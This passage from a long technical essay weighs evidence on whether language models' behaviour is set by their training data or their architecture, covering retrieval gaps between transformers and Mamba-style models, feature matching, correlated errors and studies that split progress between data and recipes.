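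Llama also has lower loss on the Pile in all four pairs trained on other data, by 0.08 to 0.17 nats. The Pile contains a lot of code and technical writing, in which exact names often recur, so Llama's direct access to earlier tokens may help. That explanation is a guess, but the pattern is consistent enough that it probably isn't noise.

The study's own models were also small and saw few tokens. Mamba never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, so the loss on that test can fall smoothly without the model getting better at choosing the right answer. None of the tests required a model to find something in a long input. GPT and Llama are both transformers, so the study mostly compares two designs, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues argued that their results would probably extend to other architectures because GPT, Llama and Mamba cover the main types.

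### Similar benchmark scores, different retrieval

The best evidence against the equal-loss version comes from *Physics of Language Models*, where Zeyuan Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. The paper compares transformers with three kinds of linear model: Mamba-2, GLA5 (an improved form of gated linear attention) and GDN2 (an improved form of Gated DeltaNet). Allen-Zhu trained each architecture with and without Canon layers, which give every token direct access to the three tokens before it.

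Models of the same size had the same depth and width and were trained on the same data in the same order. Allen-Zhu trained each one at two or three learning rates, gave the linear models equal memory, and divided their parameters between their parts in the same way. Each 8-billion-parameter run cost roughly $100,000, which makes this comparison unusually expensive.

The 8-billion-parameter models had the following results after training on a trillion tokens. WikiText perplexity measures how well a model predicts Wikipedia articles, and lower is better. The average covers 13 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, including MMLU. BabiLong asks questions about simple facts scattered through irrelevant text.

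| Model | WikiText perplexity | Benchmark average | MMLU | BabiLong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.60 | 66.9 | 60.6 | 51.3 |
| Mamba-2 | 9.36 | 67.3 | 61.6 | 39.2 |
| GLA5 | 9.47 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 44.8 |
| GDN2 | 9.38 | 68.0 | 63.1 | 42.7 |
| Transformer with Canon | 9.19 | 67.7 | 62.4 | 55.3 |
| Mamba-2 with Canon | 9.32 | 67.2 | 61.6 | 42.3 |
| GLA5 with Canon | 9.22 | 68.0 | 63.0 | 42.2 |
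| GDN2 with Canon | 9.20 | 68.2 | 64.0 | 44.8 |

The perplexities are very close. The best and worst models differ by ln(9.60/9.19) = 0.044 nats per word. The benchmark averages span 1.3 points. Someone who saw only these two columns could reasonably conclude that the architecture hardly matters, or that linear models are slightly better.

BabiLong shows a larger gap, but its questions also require some reasoning and its scores are noisy. Allen-Zhu therefore wrote a simpler test. The input gives five people's birth years in five ordinary sentences, mixed with unrelated Wikipedia text, and ends with a question about one person's birth year. The answer is always stated outright. Guessing among the five years would be right 20% of the time.

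| Background tokens | 8B transformers | 8B linear models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
| 500 | at least 99.5% | 94.9% to 98.2% |
| 2,000 | above 97% | at most 68.2% |
| 4,000 | 94.6% with Canon | at most 50.2% |

Across all three sizes, linear models scored between 72% and 98% with 500 tokens of background text, while every transformer scored at least 99.5%. With 2,000 tokens, no linear model scored above about 73%. The weaker transformer beat the best linear model at every size and text length Allen-Zhu reported in this comparison.

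These runs match models on size and training tokens rather than loss, so they are an imperfect test of the equal-loss version of the claim. The mismatch doesn't explain the result, though, because the plain transformer has the highest perplexity of the eight models and still retrieves far better than any linear model. Stopping the linear models a little earlier would raise their perplexity to the transformer's, but is unlikely to improve their retrieval.

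The transformer with Canon and GDN2 with Canon already have almost the same loss. Their WikiText perplexities are 9.19 and 9.20, a difference of about 0.001 nats per word, but their scores on birth years with 2,000 background tokens differ by at least 29 points. The match in loss is less exact than it looks because WikiText isn't the training distribution, and because Allen-Zhu reported each model's best score on each test, so a model's scores on different tests can come from runs with different learning rates.

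### Memory, and tests that miss the problem

Each layer of the 8-billion-parameter linear models keeps about a million numbers in its memory ($256 \times 4{,}096$), so five birth years are far below the limit on what a fixed-size state can copy. The models either did not learn to store the years reliably or did not learn to read them back, and accuracy scores alone can't show which.

The training setup didn't put the linear models at a disadvantage either. At the two smaller sizes, they trained on sequences three or four times as long as the transformers', and their learning-rate search included one more value. They also answered almost perfectly when there was no background text, so they could handle the question itself.

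Needle-in-a-haystack tests, a popular way to measure retrieval, miss the weakness. They hide an artificial sentence, such as one announcing a "special magic number", in unrelated text. All 24 configurations that Allen-Zhu compared at a trillion tokens scored at least 99.4% with 500 tokens of background, and two of the linear models scored 100% on one variant at 8,000 tokens. The hidden sentence stands out, which gives the model a stronger cue to keep it than it gets for a birth year in an ordinary sentence. Whether two architectures have the same retrieval ability therefore depends on whether the information looks important when the model reads it.

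Allen-Zhu also tested two-step reasoning. The prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of one of those others. Nearly every model scored about 33%, the rate expected from guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but lost most of this advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of background. Equal scores on this test don't show that the architectures are equally good at two-step reasoning, because hardly any of the models could do it.

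### Canon layers and differences that small experiments miss

A Canon layer replaces each token's vector $h_t$ with

$$h_t+\sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i\odot h_{t-i},$$

where the learned weights $w_0,\dots,w_3$ scale each coordinate separately. A transformer would otherwise have to use attention even to find out what the previous word was. Adding Canon layers at four points in every layer increases the number of parameters by less than 0.2%.

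The 8-billion-parameter transformer with Canon reached the plain transformer's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer tokens. The saving was 32% at 3 billion parameters and 25% at 1.3 billion. These percentages are approximate because MMLU scores fluctuate by 2 or 3 points between checkpoints, but reasonable changes to the calculation at the largest size gave 25% to 34%. Canon also makes each training step slower. With an early implementation that slowed steps by about 13%, a 30% token saving reduces training time by only about 20% ($0.7\times1.13\approx0.79$). A newer implementation slows training by only 2% to 3%.

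Canon also raised the 1.3-billion-parameter transformer's retrieval accuracy with 4,000 tokens of background from 39.8% to 93.1%. The full prompt could slightly exceed the transformer's 4,096-token training length, and the Canon version also used a modified position encoding, so part of this gain may come from handling longer inputs better. Still, the result shows that having attention doesn't guarantee good retrieval.

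In earlier experiments, which trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, Allen-Zhu found almost no differences between well-tuned architectures on standard benchmarks. Even the benefit of Canon was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. At a trillion tokens, the benefit appeared in every matched comparison of transformers. The later experiments also used better data, so the number of tokens may not be the only reason for the change.

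This weakens *LLMs on the Line* as evidence that architectures are interchangeable. The paper's own models trained on about 8 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the amount at which Allen-Zhu could not detect most differences between architectures. Two architectures can perform equally in a small experiment because neither has yet learned the skills on which they would differ.

Some of the results do support convergence. Gated linear attention (GLA5) lets its memory fade slightly and adds each new item. Gated DeltaNet (GDN2) first reads out what its memory already holds for that item, then writes only a correction. Without Canon, GDN2 beat GLA5 on the benchmark average at every size, by up to 1.1 points. With Canon, they were within 0.3 points of each other and their training losses nearly coincided. GDN2's advantage apparently came mostly from better access to neighboring tokens rather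 than from its more sophisticated memory.

### Differences within the transformer family

Models can differ in skills even when their architectures are more alike than a transformer and Mamba. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 transformers with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens in the same order. They then trained each on 10 billion more tokens of long documents and tested it on inputs of 32,000 tokens.

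The transformers differed in four choices that developers make to save money or stabilize training. Some normalized the vectors that attention compares, some made groups of attention heads share part of their memory, some limited attention in most layers to the nearest 4,096 tokens, and some were trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192. All four choices appear in well-known open models.

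Scores on HELMET, a collection of long-document tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The loss at the end of pretraining explained only 29% of the variation in these scores ($R^2=0.29$), and the average score on 16 ordinary benchmarks explained 17%. The number of the four choices that a model used explained 67%. The choices also interact. Restricting most layers to nearby tokens lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model whose attention heads had separate memory, but by an average of 9 points in models whose heads shared it.

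The correlation with loss is low partly because the models' losses barely varied, so loss couldn't explain much of the difference in their skills. That doesn't weaken the evidence against the equal-loss version, which rules out models with similar losses and very different skills.

More training didn't remove the gap. The worst design still scored lower after 50 billion tokens of long documents than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion. Bertsch and colleagues also continued ordinary pretraining to 2 trillion tokens for two of the designs, and the difference between them stayed fairly consistent. They used the same learning rate for all 26 models, which may have put some at a disadvantage. But the rate came from Olmo 3, and the Llama 3 design still did better than the Olmo 3 design.

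### The same optimal loss on artificial data

An older experiment shows that models can differ even when their loss is close to the minimum possible. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated text from a random grammar, a simple model with hidden states, and an existing language model restricted to 2,000 tokens. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could calculate the minimum possible loss and train models almost to that minimum.

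They then tested transfer, which is how useful a model's learned features are for a new task. In the main test, they froze the model and trained a linear classifier on its internal vectors. For the grammar, the classifier had to identify hidden grammatical categories. The irreducible loss was 3.196 nats.

| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained transformer | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
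| Transformer trained to transfer badly | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table makes perfect predictions but transfers worst. A linear classifier can use only what is easy to read from a model's vectors, and the table's vectors contain only its predicted probabilities. The transformer's vectors also make some of the underlying grammar easy to read. Larger transformers also transferred better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, and transfer kept improving after the loss stopped falling.

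Liu and colleagues traced this to the flatness of the loss around a model's weights. In a flat region, small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Even a model with the best possible predictions gets noisy updates, because the next token isn't fully predictable. They proved that, with a very small learning rate and some other conditions, this noise moves an optimal model's weights toward flatter regions without raising the loss. In their experiments, flatter models also transferred better. The normally trained transformer was more than twice as flat, by their measure, as the one trained to transfer badly.

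This is evidence against the equal-loss version if "behavior" includes what a model can learn next. It is weak evidence about architecture, because most of the comparisons varied training or size within one family. The experiments also used artificial text, and the test can't be repeated on web text because real models are too far from the lowest possible loss.

### Stored knowledge and retrieval from the input

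Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia had already found the split between knowledge and retrieval in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. They trained transformers and Mamba models with 8 billion parameters on the same data. After 1.1 trillion tokens, the Mamba models matched the transformers on an average of common-sense tests but did much worse on MMLU because of the format of its questions.

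| Model | Standard format | Answer text only |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 46.3% | 39.2% |
| Mamba | 28.0% | 39.3% |
| Mamba-2 | 29.2% | 38.2% |

In the standard format, the prompt includes five solved examples and lists four answers labeled A to D. The model must produce the right letter, so it has to connect an answer to its label. The other format leaves out the list, and the tester checks which answer's text the model assigns the highest probability. The Mamba models had learned about as much as the transformer but couldn't use the list. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 had learned the standard format well enough to come within 1.4 points of the transformer.

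In a harder retrieval task, the models had to look up a phone number in a list of names and numbers. The transformer was almost perfect on lists of up to about 4,000 tokens. The Mamba models began making mistakes at about 500 tokens, often giving a number that shared several digits with the right one. Mamba-2 still had this problem after longer training, on 3.5 trillion tokens.

The format result explains much of the apparent conflict between the newer studies. Mayilvahanan and colleagues scored the text of the correct answer, the format in which Mamba and transformers score similarly. Their tests also mostly measured what models had stored in their weights, whereas the birth-year and phone-book tests measured whether models could use information that was only in the prompt.

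In these studies, models with the same loss mostly score similarly on tests of stored knowledge, but their scores on retrieval from the input depend mostly on architecture. A likely reason is that general knowledge helps predict a large share of ordinary text, so a model that lacks much of it will have a noticeably higher loss. Exact retrieval, like other rarely needed skills, matters for far fewer tokens, so a model that fails at it can still reach the same loss by predicting other tokens slightly better.

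Models with similar loss sometimes differ on knowledge tests too. These differences are small or change direction with the data, whereas the retrieval gap favors transformers in every comparison of this kind. In Allen-Zhu's runs, GDN2 beat Mamba-2 by 1.5 points on MMLU with almost the same perplexity, though that is within the usual fluctuation between checkpoints. The ARC-Easy gap between Mamba and Llama also concerns knowledge more than retrieval.

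Hybrid models give further evidence that retrieval depends on attention, because a small amount of it was enough to remove the weakness. Waleffe and colleagues built a 56-layer model with 24 Mamba-2 layers and only 4 attention layers. It beat the transformer on all 12 standard benchmarks. After additional training on longer inputs, a version of it could look up numbers perfectly in a phone book of more than 150,000 tokens.

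How much data a model needs to learn retrieval depends on its architecture. In a smaller synthetic experiment with many retrieval examples, transformers with Canon quickly became almost perfect, while the linear models struggled to reach 99% on the same examples. A defender of the dataset view could still argue that the linear models only needed different data, and Allen-Zhu doesn't rule out that a better mixture, or perhaps 10 trillion tokens, would teach them to retrieve reliably.

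### What a decisive experiment would measure

Nobody has yet combined exact loss matching with a good test of retrieval at a large scale. To do so, researchers would train a transformer, a linear model and a hybrid on the same data in the same order, as Allen-Zhu did. They would save frequent checkpoints and, at several loss levels, choose one from each model so that all three have equal loss on held-out text from the training distribution. Allen-Zhu's released weights aren't enough for this, because they include only the transformers.

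The comparison also needs a baseline, because two transformers with different random seeds will not behave identically. Researchers can test whether a transformer and a linear model with equal losses differ more than two transformers with different seeds do. Adding models trained on a different dataset would then show how much of a difference in behavior comes from chance, how much from architecture and how much from data.

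At each loss level, the researchers would test stored knowledge with questions that don't list possible answers, then test how well the models retrieve ordinary facts as the amount of background text increases. They would also report loss separately for tokens that repeat something from earlier in the context and for all other tokens. If the linear model does worse on the repeated tokens and slightly better on the rest, the two models are a real example of a pair like Cedar and Elm, the invented models with equal average loss but different skills.

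How the retrieval gap changes as the loss falls would matter more than its size at any single loss. If it shrinks toward the difference between random seeds, the equal-loss version of the claim may be a good approximation for sufficiently well-trained models. If it stays large, that version fails for a skill people use whenever they ask a model about a document. Repeating the runs with more retrieval examples in the training data would then show how much data it takes to make up for the lack of attention.

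## Comparisons of outputs, errors and internal features

Researchers can also compare two models directly by looking at the probabilities they assign, the mistakes they make and their internal features. These comparisons provide evidence that models converge on similar typical next-word predictions and learn in a similar order. The evidence for convergence in learning strategies, internal mechanisms and rare errors is much weaker.

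### A scale for similarity

Two transformers trained on the same data give different outputs if their random seeds differ, so the difference between seeds is the baseline for judging a difference between architectures. (The seed sets the starting weights and usually the order of the data.) Suppose the log-probabilities that a transformer and a Mamba model give to a set of words correlate at 0.93. If two transformers with different seeds also correlate at 0.93, changing the architecture made no further difference. If they correlate at 0.99, one transformer leaves 2% of the variance in the other's log-probabilities unexplained ($1-0.99^2$), while the Mamba model leaves 14%, about seven times as much.

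The decisive experiment described earlier would supply this scale. Call the average difference in behavior between two seeds $D_{\text{seed}}$, between two architectures with equal losses $D_{\text{arch}}$, and between two datasets $D_{\text{data}}$. The equal-loss version predicts

$$D_{\text{arch}}\approx D_{\text{seed}},$$

while the comparative version predicts only that $D_{\text{data}}>D_{\text{arch}}$. Two architectures can't start from the same weights, so $D_{\text{arch}}$ always includes some variation between seeds.

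Comparisons of internal features also need untrained networks as a control. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) reports that two untrained vision networks with the same architecture agree on which inputs are near each other, with a mean overlap of 0.83, compared with about 0.54 across architecture families. Some of the similarity between networks trained from different seeds may therefore not come from the data. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) also uses random noise and raw pixels as controls, because two networks could look alike just by preserving the strongest patterns in the input.

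### Word predictions and the order of learning

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* comes closest to this design for outputs. For each of six seeds, the researchers trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia transformer, a 130-million-parameter Mamba and a 169-million-parameter RWKV (a modern recurrent network) on identical web text. They added existing transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, for a total of 1,418 checkpoints, only about 120 of which were not from transformers.

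They recorded the log-probability that each instance gave to one word in each of about 78,000 sentences that were not in any of the training data. They compared these values with three simple statistics: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words in a training corpus, and how similar its meaning is to that of the earlier words.

All the models went through the same phases. Their predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then the frequencies of word pairs, then those of longer sequences. The fit of a weighted sum of these three statistics peaked early in training, when it explained 86% to 98% of the variance in log-probabilities. It then declined but stayed above 50% even for the largest models.

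From step 80 onward, the log-probabilities of the 18 newly trained models correlated at 0.93 or more, both between seeds and between architectures. This is good evidence that the three architectures typically make similar predictions. However, both sets of correlations could be at least 0.93 without $D_{\text{arch}}$ being equal to $D_{\text{seed}}$. The researchers also matched the models by training step rather than by loss.

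Correlations this high are also easier to reach than they seem. Suppose simple statistics explain 86% of the variance in each of two models, with the same weights. If the remaining parts have a correlation of $\rho$, the overall correlation is

$$0.86+0.14\rho.$$

An overall correlation of 0.93 then requires a $\rho$ of only 0.5. Two models could agree this well mostly because both have learned which words are common.

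The experiment was also unlikely to detect the differences that appear in larger models. Each new model trained on about 2 billion tokens, a fiftieth of the amount in Allen-Zhu's early runs, and even those runs were too short to reveal most differences. The test used single sentences, so a model's ability to retrieve information from a long input hardly affected the results.

Transformers trained on the Pile and on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, went through the same phases, although the timing varied. This consistency counts against the claim that data decides everything, and the researchers suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the main cause. The shared phases could still come from the data, because two large collections of English have similar word statistics. The regressions did fit about equally well when the researchers took the word counts from the other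 corpus. But if similar data explains the consistency, the result can't show that data matters more than architecture, because the measure barely changes with either.

The architectures do differ on other measures of output. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) measures how far models' next-token distributions are from random, across several kinds of prompt. Three families of transformers had nearly the same profile despite different training data, with correlations above 0.93. Mamba-2's profile correlated with theirs at only 0.58 to 0.72, and its distributions were about twice as far from random. Mamba-2 was also smaller than the transformers and had different training data, so architecture may not be the only cause.

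### Matching features in Mamba and Pythia

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) provides the best seed baseline for internal features. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, tends to be active on a recognizable kind of text, such as digits or a particular word ending.

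Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, two models with the same training data and tokenizer. They ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with its own. They repeated the search in a Pythia model with another seed and in a second set of autoencoders for the original Pythia model.

| Where they searched for a match | Average best correlation |
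|---|---|
| Same Pythia model, new autoencoders | 0.81 |
| Pythia with another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Comparing the 0.74 average with the baselines shows that architecture has only a small effect. Retraining the autoencoders alone lowers the average to 0.81, changing the model's seed as well lowers it to 0.76, and changing the architecture too lowers it to 0.74. On this measure, $D_{\text{arch}}$ is close to $D_{\text{seed}}$.

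The comparison may slightly favor Mamba, which has 24 layers to Pythia's 12. Because the dictionaries were the same size at every layer, the search had twice as many Mamba features to choose from, which tends to produce closer best matches. The strongest matches were mostly simple features that respond to single tokens, while more complex features matched less well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders miss some features and that rare ones may behave differently across models. They also didn't test a model trained on other data, so they have no $D_{\text{data}}$ for comparison.

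*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reports a more dramatic result from much weaker evidence. The paper compares Mamba-130m with Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and concludes that 99.98% of Mamba's features align strongly with a Pythia feature. It scores each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which at least one is. Any score above 0.35 counts as strong alignment, but the highest score for any feature was 0.41. For two equally common features, a score of 0.41 means that each is active on only 58% of the tokens that activate the other.

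The researchers chose the threshold after seeing the range of scores, and they had no baseline from random pairs or from a second seed. Chance can produce fairly high scores. For example, two unrelated features each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33. The models also differed in size, and the Pythia dictionary had 32,768 features to Mamba's 12,288, which makes a good match easier to find. The 99.98% figure is therefore very weak evidence of convergence.

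Comparing autoencoders with dictionaries of different sizes can also hide differences between models. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) withdraws an earlier count of 283 features selective for market conditions in one model and 170 in the other, because the autoencoders had different sizes. With dictionaries of equal size, the counts were 115 for Mamba and 20 for the transformer, a much larger ratio.

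### The same algorithm from different parts

Two models can also have matching features but compute them differently. Wang and colleagues studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. A model that has seen "A B" predicts "B" when "A" appears again. In a transformer, one attention head typically records at "B" that "A" came before it. When "A" appears again, another head finds that record and copies "B".

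Wang and colleagues traced the process in Mamba by replacing selected internal values with values from an altered input and measuring how much the prediction changed. The most important step was in layer 17, where a short convolution combined A and B and wrote the pair into the model's memory. Mamba did this one token late, at the token after B, and they couldn't explain why.

They describe this as the same algorithm with different components. This reasonably describes how the models store and look up a pair. But Mamba still has to hold the pair in its fixed-size state, so the finding is compatible with the retrieval gap described earlier.

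### How representations change across depth

Some large-scale properties of the internal vectors differ much more than the feature matches suggest. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, compared 21 trained models: six transformers, nine state-space or other linear models, and six hybrids. At each layer they measured how many directions the token vectors spread across, using the effective rank

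$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the $k$-th direction in the total spread. If the vectors spread equally over ten directions, the effective rank is 10. If one direction dominates, it is close to 1.

On average, the effective rank at the transformers' last layer was 87.3% of its peak across layers, compared with 55.2% for the linear models. The 21 models differed in size and training data, but a subset trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer allows a fairer comparison.

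| Model | Share of peak rank kept at the last layer |
|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 93.3% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 91.4% |
| Mamba 1.4B | 35.4% |
| Mamba 2.8B | 30.1% |
| Mamba-2 1.3B | 35.3% |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 36.0% |

The comparison has no baseline across random seeds. As a rough substitute, the two sizes of each architecture differ by at most about 5 points, while Pythia and the Mamba models differ by more than 55. The Mamba models have twice as many layers as Pythia, which may contribute to the gap.

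The gap doesn't appear in every linear model, since DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet kept over 92% of their peak effective rank. When Hoang and colleagues replaced many of the trained weights with random ones, the contrast reversed, and the linear models had three to nine times the transformers' effective rank at the output. The narrowing of Mamba's representations therefore came from training rather than from the recurrent design alone, and training on the same data did not narrow Pythia's.

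These results don't contradict the feature matches, because effective rank depends on how strongly a model uses each direction and feature matching does not. The review *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites recent evidence that apparent convergence depends crucially on the measure of similarity. Nielsen and colleagues proved that even nearly identical predictions don't guarantee similar representations.

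### Strategies learned from the same data

In-context regression gives a clearer view of a model's strategy because researchers know the best possible method. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) trained single-layer transformers and Mamba-2 models to predict the next value in a sequence from noisy earlier evidence. The best predictor weights all past evidence equally in one task and gives exponentially less weight to older evidence in the other.

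The dataset for each task specified one best strategy, but across 20 seeds the transformers learned flatter weights and Mamba-2 learned decaying ones on both tasks. Mamba-2's total excess error was 1.9 times the transformer's on the task that called for equal weights, while the transformer's was 4.3 times Mamba-2's on the other task.

Arda and colleagues then chose starting weights that favored the opposite strategy, without changing either architecture. This largely closed both gaps, so each model could represent either strategy, but one was easier for it to learn, which is an inductive bias. The result is compatible with the limit version of the claim, since nothing in the design prevents the two models from eventually agreeing. But it counts against the idea that the dataset alone determines the strategy a finite model learns.

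These models didn't have equal losses, so the experiment doesn't test the equal-loss version of the claim. The tasks were also artificial, and the models were tiny. On another synthetic task, *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports an average error of 0.411 bits for LSTMs and 0.024 for Mamba over five seeds, with standard deviations below 0.01. Architecture clearly affected the error more than the seed did, but the losses again differed.

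### Does shared architecture predict shared errors?

If data determines behavior, models trained on similar data should make similar mistakes even when their architectures differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 349 open models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing among the wrong answers.

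They then estimated how this rate depends on what two models have in common. Sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6 percentage points and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6, in each case with the other factor and the models' accuracy and size held fixed. This seems to show that architecture matters even after accounting for the developer.

The regression doesn't show that architecture accounts for the 7.6 points. Its architecture variable is a software label such as "Llama" or "Qwen2", and most of these labels refer to transformers with only small differences in design. Many of the models are modified copies of a few base models, published by different people. Two copies of the same base model count as having different developers and the same architecture, even though they inherited the same weights and pretraining data. The regression has no variable for training data, so this shared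 inheritance could account for all 7.6 points.

Labels can also leave out connections between models. In a second dataset of 71 models, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Accuracy predicted shared errors more strongly in that second dataset. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on wrong answers was about 13.5 points higher, compared with 2.2 points for a shared developer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a score that corrects for accuracy:

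$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that answers drawn from the two models' probabilities agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracy. On four-option questions, if both models assign the right answer an average probability of 70%, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.7^2+0.3^2/3=0.52$. An observed agreement of 0.76 then gives a $\kappa$ of 0.5, halfway between chance and the maximum.

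The convergence claim predicts that more capable models will become more alike, but there are other explanations for this trend. Better models may share more training data, or may mostly miss questions that have one very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. Errors on multiple-choice tests can also reflect a preference for certain answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that this preference was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill, though it depended mostly on one small model.

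Correlations between forecasting errors can overstate how similar models' mistakes are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), so the same outcome is part of every model's error on a question. If every event had a true probability of 50% and two forecasters estimated it with independent errors that had a standard deviation of 0.2, the outcomes would have a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's estimation errors would add 0.04. The shared outcomes alone would then produce a correlation of $0.25/0.29\approx0.86$.

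The studies here neither show nor rule out that shared architecture predicts shared errors once training data is taken into account. A test could start with two models from Kim and colleagues' collection, a Falcon3 transformer and a Falcon3 Mamba model, which come from the same developer and have about 7 billion parameters each. But their accuracies differed, at 41% and 34%, and a fair test would also need several seeds of each.

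Random seeds matter most for rare failures. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models with the same training recipe can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. So if a prompt breaks a transformer but not a Mamba model, the cause could be the architecture or the seed.

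## Attempts to divide progress between data and model design

Language models have improved greatly since 2019, and developers have changed both their training data and their designs. Several people have tried to estimate how much of the improvement came from each. Their estimates bear on the comparative version of the claim, that data matters more than architecture. They mostly favor data, but they depend heavily on the models and datasets compared and on what counts as data.

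### Millidge's case for data

Forecasters usually split AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which includes everything that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. In August 2025 Beren Millidge argued that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading because much of what it covers is better data. Patel (2026) introduces Millidge as chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*.

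According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the best argument that data drives most software progress is that training data has changed much more than model design. Developers have moved from barely curated web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do. They also pay a lot for it. Surge AI, one of their suppliers, had over $1 billion in revenue. Designs changed less over the same period. For instance, Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better.

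None of this evidence measures how much of the progress came from data. Developers' spending on data shows that they value it, but not how much they gain from it. Qwen3's dataset is also larger than Llama 2's, so part of Qwen3's advantage comes from more compute. Millidge also acknowledged that "better" data here means data closer to what the benchmarks test. Llama 2 may well perform better on material the benchmarks don't cover, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

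Millidge based the argument mainly on experience and suggested testing it by training a 2022 design and a 2025 design separately on 2022 data and on 2025 data, with compute held fixed. Millidge expected the datasets to make the larger difference.

### Crossing old and new models with old and new data

About a year later, Patel and Han (2026) published a larger experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public model recipe and a public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which consists of text that a classifier selected from scrapes of the whole internet as likely to improve a model.

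Patel and Han trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using a shared tokenizer and budgets of up to $10^{19}$ FLOPs. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, and used several training seeds to reduce the noise. They couldn't compare them by loss, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its training data.

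At the largest budget, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7. An additive model, in which each dataset and each recipe raises the score by a fixed amount, explained 88% of the variance in scores. Patel and Han concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent.

This is good evidence for the comparative version, because the experiment varies data and recipe separately, which observational studies can't do. But every recipe is a transformer, so the result doesn't show how a transformer compares with Mamba or an LSTM. Besides architecture, a recipe includes the optimizer, the initial weights, the learning-rate schedule and other training settings, so the architectural changes account for only part of the 3.7.

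The size of the data gain also depends on the benchmarks. A filter that selects text for its effect on test scores will look better when evaluated on similar tests than on a random sample of the web. Even the ranking of two datasets can change with the test, as it did for C4 and the Pile in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' runs.

### The two gains overlap

If the gains were fully independent, a developer who adopted both the newest data and the newest recipe would gain a factor of $12.0\times3.7\approx44$. Patel and Han put the joint gain at 1.57 times a year, which is only

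$$1.57^6\approx15$$

over six years. So some of what better data provides, a better recipe provides too.

The credit therefore depends on which improvement comes first. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 starting point, the joint factor of 15 splits as follows.

| Order | Gain from data | Gain from recipe | Data's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12.0 | 1.25 | 92% |
| Recipe first | 4.0 | 3.7 | 52% |

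The shares use logarithms, since the gains multiply. Data comes out ahead in both orders, but in one of them only barely.

An additive model can fit well even when the gains interact strongly, so the 88% figure is compatible with this much overlap. The four combinations of the oldest and newest recipes and data provide an example. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of the gain, then relative to the old recipe on old data, the score is 0.57 for the new recipe alone, 1.08 for the new data alone and 1.18 for both. Independent gains would have given 1.65 for both. The best additive model still explains 94% of the variance in these four scores, because most of the variance is the difference between old and new data.

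### Adding an LSTM reverses the ranking

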